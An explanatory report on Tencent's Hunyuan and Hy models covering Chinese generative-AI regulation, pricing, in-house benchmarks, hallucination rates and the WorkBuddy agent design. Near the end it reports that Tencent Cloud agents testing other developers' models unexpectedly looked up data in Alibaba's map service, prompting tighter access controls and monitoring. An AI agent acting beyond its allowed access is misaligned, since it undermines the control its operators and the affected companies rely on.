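Article 2 applies the measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes research and uses that do not reach the public. The April draft would have covered the research stage too. In *平衡与发展* (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun thought the change would greatly reduce the burden on developers and reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

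Article 17 also requires providers of services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) describes these as the core regulatory requirements for such products. It also mentions that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July because they lacked the licences required under earlier rules. Releasing a consumer chatbot without permission was therefore risky for a company as prominent as Tencent.

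Selling to businesses was easier, but some business uses still fell under the rules. A retailer that uses Hunyuan to help its staff find product information is using it internally. If it puts the same model in a chat window for shoppers, it is offering a service to the public, and it may have further duties if the service can influence opinion. Under a later guide from the Guangzhou city government, companies that call someone else's approved model through an API don't have to repeat the full filing for the model, but they do have to register a public service of this kind.

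Tencent gave commercial reasons for focusing on businesses. In the launch announcement, Tong said the company was balancing the excitement of consumer chatbots with businesses' need to work efficiently, cut costs and protect their data. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Global Times that Tencent believed it could show the model's value better by serving companies. These reasons fit what Tong had been arguing since June and explain why Tencent wanted business customers, but regulation better explains why the public had to wait. Regulators had approved eight other companies' chatbots in August, and Tencent was ready to open its own as soon as it had permission.

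The rules also covered fewer of Tong's customers than his comments to CNBC might suggest. A false answer in an internal sales report could cost a company money without reaching the public. The guardrails he praised did little about such errors, which the company and its supplier had to handle themselves.

### When the public chatbot opened

Tencent did not open a public chatbot on 7 September. Confusion about this probably began before the event, when Tencent wrote online that it would release one that day. NBC DFW repeated this, and AASTOCKS's *騰訊(00700.HK)混元大模型正式亮相 將公布大模型和AI聊天機械人* reported on the morning of the summit that Tencent would announce a chatbot. Gao then wrote that Hunyuan was available to the public through Tencent Cloud, but described API access and fine-tuning, which are services for developers.

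After the launch, Cao wrote that the chatbot's public debut was still on hold, and Global Times reported that there was no timetable for opening it to individual users. A version was available inside WeChat by invitation only, according to DailyAI (2023).

The regulator approved the chatbot about a week later, by Friday 15 September at the latest. Tencent said that day that it would officially launch the model to the public after receiving regulatory approval, as reported in Reuters' *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval* (2023). That wording doesn't make clear whether Tencent already had approval, but TechNode later confirmed that the company got permission within days of the September debut.

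In October 2023, Tencent upgraded Hunyuan and gave the public access to a tool that generates images from written descriptions. Tencent said the new version outperformed GPT-3.5 in Chinese. This was more specific than Jiang's phrase "many respects", but it still compared Hunyuan with OpenAI's older model. More than 180 Tencent applications now used Hunyuan, up from about 50 at the launch.

By September 2024 the number was nearly 700, but this included separate uses as well as whole businesses, according to Huanqiu's *腾讯推出新一代大模型"混元Turbo" 定价低 50%* (2024). By then Tencent Cloud was selling several sizes of Hunyuan and specialised versions for coding and role-playing, and had opened access to individual developers as well as companies.

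## A choice of models and agents for companies in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Tencent sold Hunyuan in more sizes and versions. In 2025 it also added a model from a competitor, DeepSeek, to its Yuanbao chatbot. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Tong still cites this integration to explain why his division offers other companies' models, as he did in a June 2026 interview with Jiemian News, a Chinese business site.

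### From Hunyuan to a choice of models

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Tong said different models serve different purposes, though people tend to picture AI as one big super system. According to Tencent Cloud, he said customers want choices, so its strategy was to provide "model agnostic" products. He had already recommended open-source models to many customers on the day Hunyuan launched.

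In May 2026 Tencent Cloud launched TokenHub, its current Model-as-a-Service platform, outside China. A company connects its software to TokenHub once and can then use Tencent's Hy models or other developers' models, according to Tencent Cloud's *Tencent Rolls Out New AI Tools and Enterprise Solutions for Global Markets* (2026). The company can also control access and allocate its tokens from one place.

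Tong told Jiemian News in June that the automatic mode in WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, sends different questions to different models. It might use a cheap model to reword an email and a stronger one to find the mistake in a year of sales figures. He gave the commercial reasons in a second Jiemian News interview that October. Many customers don't want to depend on one model, the rankings can change every two weeks, and the cheapest model for one task may not be the cheapest for another.

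Automatic selection is convenient, but Tencent's software, rather than the customer, chooses the model. A bank that tests one model on its own documents learns little about how another will handle them. It would probably want to use the model it tested for important tasks and automatic selection for routine ones.

Being able to switch models also doesn't make it easy to leave WorkBuddy. A reporter asked Tong whether a departing company could take its agents and its skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) with it. Tong said it could take the skills because they are just text, but he didn't say the same about the agents. He added that, as the supplier, he naturally wanted customers to stay.

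The policy extends to Tencent's own products. In the October interview, a journalist said that WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, doesn't use Hunyuan as its main model. Tong didn't dispute this. He said WeChat handles extremely sensitive personal chats and serves over a billion people, so unlike WorkBuddy, it couldn't sustain a model with more than a trillion parameters.

### Scarce computing power

A wide choice of models is of limited use if the cloud company lacks the machines to run them. Tong said in June 2026 that Tencent had been short of computing power for years and had put its own needs first, including training Hunyuan and running WeChat, Tencent Meeting and Yuanbao. Renting graphics processors to cloud customers was a lower priority. Tencent rented them to some prominent customers but couldn't meet everyone's needs.

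He defended the order by pointing out that the internal products also serve outside users. But a company that wants to rent processors for its own model still has to compete for capacity with its supplier's apps, which are some of the most popular in China.

Tong expected more Chinese-made chips in the second half of 2026 and hoped they would at least improve the service for customers running finished models. He ruled out designing chips in-house because a new design would not create more manufacturing capacity. In 2023 he had also hoped that supply would improve within months. Yicai Global reported that when users asked the Hunyuan team about chip restrictions in November 2026, the team said it was getting the most out of its existing resources. This suggests that the shortage was not over.

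### Tong's reply to the charge that Tencent was slow

Tong partly blamed computing power for Tencent's reputation for being late to AI. He also told Jiemian News that a company with so many businesses could not lead in all of them at once. Zheng and Liao reported in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* that Yao Shunyu made a similar case at the same conference, calling AI "a long-term game".

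Tong was more candid in his August essay, admitting that the criticism had made him anxious and that competitors had attracted more attention, according to 紫牛新闻. But he argued that starting early might not matter most. Apple released the Newton, a handheld computer, in the early 1990s and took more than a decade to reach the iPhone, while early leaders such as Nokia and BlackBerry fell behind. He compared AI to a marathon in which the runners had perhaps just finished the first kilometre. He had used the same image at the Hunyuan launch three years earlier.

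The phone analogy shows that an early lead can disappear, but not that a late starter will catch up. Apple is also an odd example of a late starter because it had worked on handheld devices for years. WorkBuddy is better evidence for Tong because it became popular without an early plan. It grew out of Tencent Cloud's purchase of coding.net, which made tools for software developers and lost money. During the years of cost-cutting, CSIG nearly scaled the work back. The team released a coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in 2024 and adapted it for office workers in early 2026, once models could work on long tasks. Tong wrote that the team had not seen the opportunity coming, though people might assume it had.

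### What Hy3 and Hy4 changed for customers

Tencent continued with Hunyuan while also offering other models. By June 2026, about 80 percent of Yuanbao's users had used Hy3, which was still in preview, and Tong said these users were noticeably more likely to keep using the app.

Price matters more to companies. The finished version of Hy3 cost 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens at its July launch, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan Hy3, integrates model across multiple products* (2026). The travel company with 10,000 queries a day would pay 10 yuan a day for input, down from 1,000 yuan with Tencent's largest model in early 2024.

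Hy4 can do more than Hy3 but costs more. It can understand images, operate ordinary software through the screen as well as typed commands, and take in about a million tokens at once, roughly four times as many as Hy3. TechNode reports that the preview cost $0.834 per million input tokens, compared with about $0.15 for Hy3. Tencent kept the preview's price for the finished model. The travel company would pay over five times as much for its input, which makes little sense if most customers only ask simple questions, such as when breakfast is served.

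Tencent released Hy4's weights (its trained parameters) on 20 November under a licence that permits commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). A company can therefore run Hy4 without waiting for space on Tencent's machines, but it would need a lot of hardware, because the language part of the model alone has 770 billion parameters.

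Tencent also acknowledged that Hy4 was still well behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026) reports that the gap was especially large on Tencent's own hard tests of advanced maths, long software projects and questions about images. Tong's division therefore has a good reason to keep offering alternatives.

### Testing models on real work

Tong credited Yao with changing how Tencent judged Hunyuan. The team had cared about public benchmark scores, but its main measure became how well the model worked in products. Tencent develops its models and products together, which it calls "co-design".

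Yao explained the reasons in his June conversation with Tong, published by 半月谈. Developers can easily tune a model to a public test without making it more useful. Benchmark questions also tend to be long and precise, while users may type a vague sentence or two and then keep asking follow-ups. Tong recalled that early versions of Yuanbao had trouble following instructions over several turns, and said that users' needs differed considerably from what benchmarks tested.

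Tencent therefore built its own tests. For the Hy3 preview, these included server programming tasks and software development work by real users, according to Tencent (2026). It also released previews to find faults that no test had caught. This has only partly worked. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* warned that the model reasoned for too long and checked its own work too much. Nearly three months later, the Hunyuan team told Reddit users that "overthinking" was still a known issue and the hardest behaviour to fix in the later stages of training. The team had trained the cheaper Hy4 flash to reason more briefly.

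Hy4's finance test shows what this approach can offer a buyer. Tencent's model team and its financial technology business asked 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, to judge answers to 579 real tasks without knowing which model had written them. Tencent reported these average scores:

| Model | Average score | Points behind Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 3.04 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 2.97 | 0.07 |
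| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.68 | 0.36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.68 | 0.36 |

An investment firm would learn more from this test than from a set of exam questions. But Hy4's lead over DeepSeek is small, and the comparison covers only open models. Tencent had also trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of tasks from real financial work, so the test suited its strengths.

Another disadvantage of private tests is that outsiders can't repeat them. Some Reddit users complained that Tencent had not published Hy4's scores on two common benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE Bench. The team replied that these older tests no longer distinguish between good models and that it publishes results on harder ones. That is reasonable, but customers still have to trust Tencent's reported results from its product tests or run their own tests.

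### Error rates

Tencent's hallucination figures are more useful than in 2023, when it gave only a percentage reduction, because buyers can now see how many errors remain. In Tencent's internal tests, the rate fell from 12.95 percent for the Hy4 preview to 7.2 percent for Hy4. That cut of about 44 percent is within the range Tencent claimed for the first Hunyuan. If the travel company's questions were as hard as Tencent's, 720 of its 10,000 daily answers would contain a hallucination.

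Tencent linked the improvement to better search for finance and other office work, including checks that facts are consistent. A question about a hotel's check-in time is probably easier, so the results may not apply to it. Errors from unsupported assumptions fell further, from 23.1 to 5.6 percent. The preview's rate for these errors was higher than its hallucination rate, so Tencent must have counted the two separately or used different sets of questions, and the rates should not be added together.

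Tencent also reported that Hy4 had a pass rate of 96.15 percent on WorkBuddy tasks, or about one failure in every 26 tasks. It didn't explain what counted as a pass. A clumsy slide and an invented sales figure might both count as failures, although the invented figure would be more serious because it could mislead a board meeting.

### Personal agents and service agents

Tong's August essay is his fullest account of who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. Personal agents act for their user, doing work such as writing emails, researching a subject or drafting a report. WorkBuddy is Tencent's main example. Service agents act for their provider and are responsible for the data they give out. They might answer customers' questions, help sales staff find product information or handle enquiries to the legal department.

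He gave the example of an employee who needs a report on a customer. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The employee describes the report to WorkBuddy, which works out the goal, divides up the work and starts a draft.
2. The draft needs customer records, product details, pricing rules or a contract template, so WorkBuddy asks the service agent responsible for them.
3. The service agent checks the employee's identity and which data that person may see.
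4. It organises the permitted information and returns it to WorkBuddy for the report.

Both checks happen at step 3, before any sensitive data reaches WorkBuddy. If a salesperson who handles Guangzhou hotels asks for the discounts for every hotel in China, the service agent should return only the Guangzhou ones. Tong explained in October that WorkBuddy shouldn't search the database itself because a database does not contain all the business rules and access rights needed to decide what each employee may see.

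The design works only if the service agent can identify the employee behind each request. If every request from WorkBuddy arrived through one account with broad access, the check would protect very little. Even with the check in place, WorkBuddy could copy a 12 percent discount as 21 percent, or the employee could send the finished document to the wrong customer.

Tencent Cloud sells a platform for building service agents, called ADP. Tong listed the following functions:

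- workflow orchestration, which sets the order of the steps, so that an identity check comes before a data search
- retrieval from the company's documents
- tool calling, which lets the agent use other software
- debugging and evaluation, so that developers can find faults and test the answers
- security governance, for managing the agent's security
- system integration, which connects the agent to the company's existing software

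Retrieval is a sensible addition to the fine-tuning Tong recommended in 2023. The other functions work well only if the customer sets good rules. ADP can enforce an access limit, for example, but someone at the company has to decide that junior sales staff may not see the contract.

Tong's principle is also easier to apply when one company provides everything. Software can't compensate anyone, so the duty has to fall on its provider. But a retailer might build an agent on Tencent's platform using another developer's model, and an error could come from any of the three companies. When reporters asked Tong in June about charging for results instead of tokens, he said this would easily lead to disputes, because a supplier often contributes only part of the result. Blame for a bad result is just as hard to divide, and a retailer that pays by the token is also charged for wrong answers.

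### WorkBuddy's adoption and AI-written code

Tong reported at Tencent's October 2026 conference that the enterprise version of WorkBuddy, launched in March, had customers in more than 50 industries. Its customers included half of China's 500 largest companies and 60 percent of the top 100. WorkBuddy had handled nine billion task requests in seven months, and its users could choose from over 200,000 skills.

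The company figures don't show how many employees at each firm use WorkBuddy. A firm could be counted even if only one department tried it. Monthly users are better evidence of regular use. The research firm QuestMobile put them at 32.35 million in the third quarter, according to Caijing, a Chinese financial news site.

In June, Tencent had no commercial target for WorkBuddy. By October the product was earning some revenue by serving companies' security and management needs, but Tong said he still wasn't giving the team a target. He judged success first by whether users would be willing to give the product up, and then by whether savings and new income covered the cost of tokens. He thought office AI had already passed this test. He said companies that failed to reorganise around it could still pay without seeing a return, and that many companies now mainly wanted to know how to use it safely.

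He also suggested token use as a rough sign of how much users value a task, though he admitted it isn't rigorous. Hy4's overthinking is a good reason for caution, because a model that checks its work five times will use more tokens than one that checks it once, even if the answer is the same.

Tong's warnings about AI-written code come from his own division's experience. WorkBuddy's team released more than 40 versions in its first three months. AI wrote nearly all the code, while people directed and checked it. Tong told reporters in October that such code can be hard to manage without enough constraints. Testing teams were under enormous pressure because they had to combine several times as much code without letting through bugs or security holes.

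Tong had described part of the answer in June. He said developers now decided how to test a feature when they first wrote down what it should do, rather than at the end. Experienced engineers still spent time on what generated code may overlook, such as how to run a service for very large numbers of users. But small teams working in parallel could interfere with one another's changes, and merging their work took considerable effort. Tong said nobody yet had a clear way to organise this.

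### Security and misuse

Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive material. It filtered out content on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent's own tests found no sign of a heightened risk that Hy4 would help people break into software, and found that the model could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier, according to Internetua's account of a Reuters report. Tencent published a safety evaluation card with the weights. But anyone can download and retrain the model, so a user could try to teach it what Tencent left out.

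The company made these statements. No statement by Tong on catastrophic risk or loss of control was found in the coverage of his 2026 interviews and August essay.

In October 2026 Tencent disclosed that agents linked to Tencent Cloud, Tong's division, had behaved unexpectedly while testing other developers' models. While browsing the web, the agents looked for information in Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that its Hunyuan models were not involved and that an internal review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control of agents' internet access and closer monitoring.

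Who made the model matters less than Tencent's answer implied, because Tencent ran the agents and gave them web access, so it was in the best position to stop them. A company that uses WorkBuddy or ADP with someone else's model will be in much the same position.
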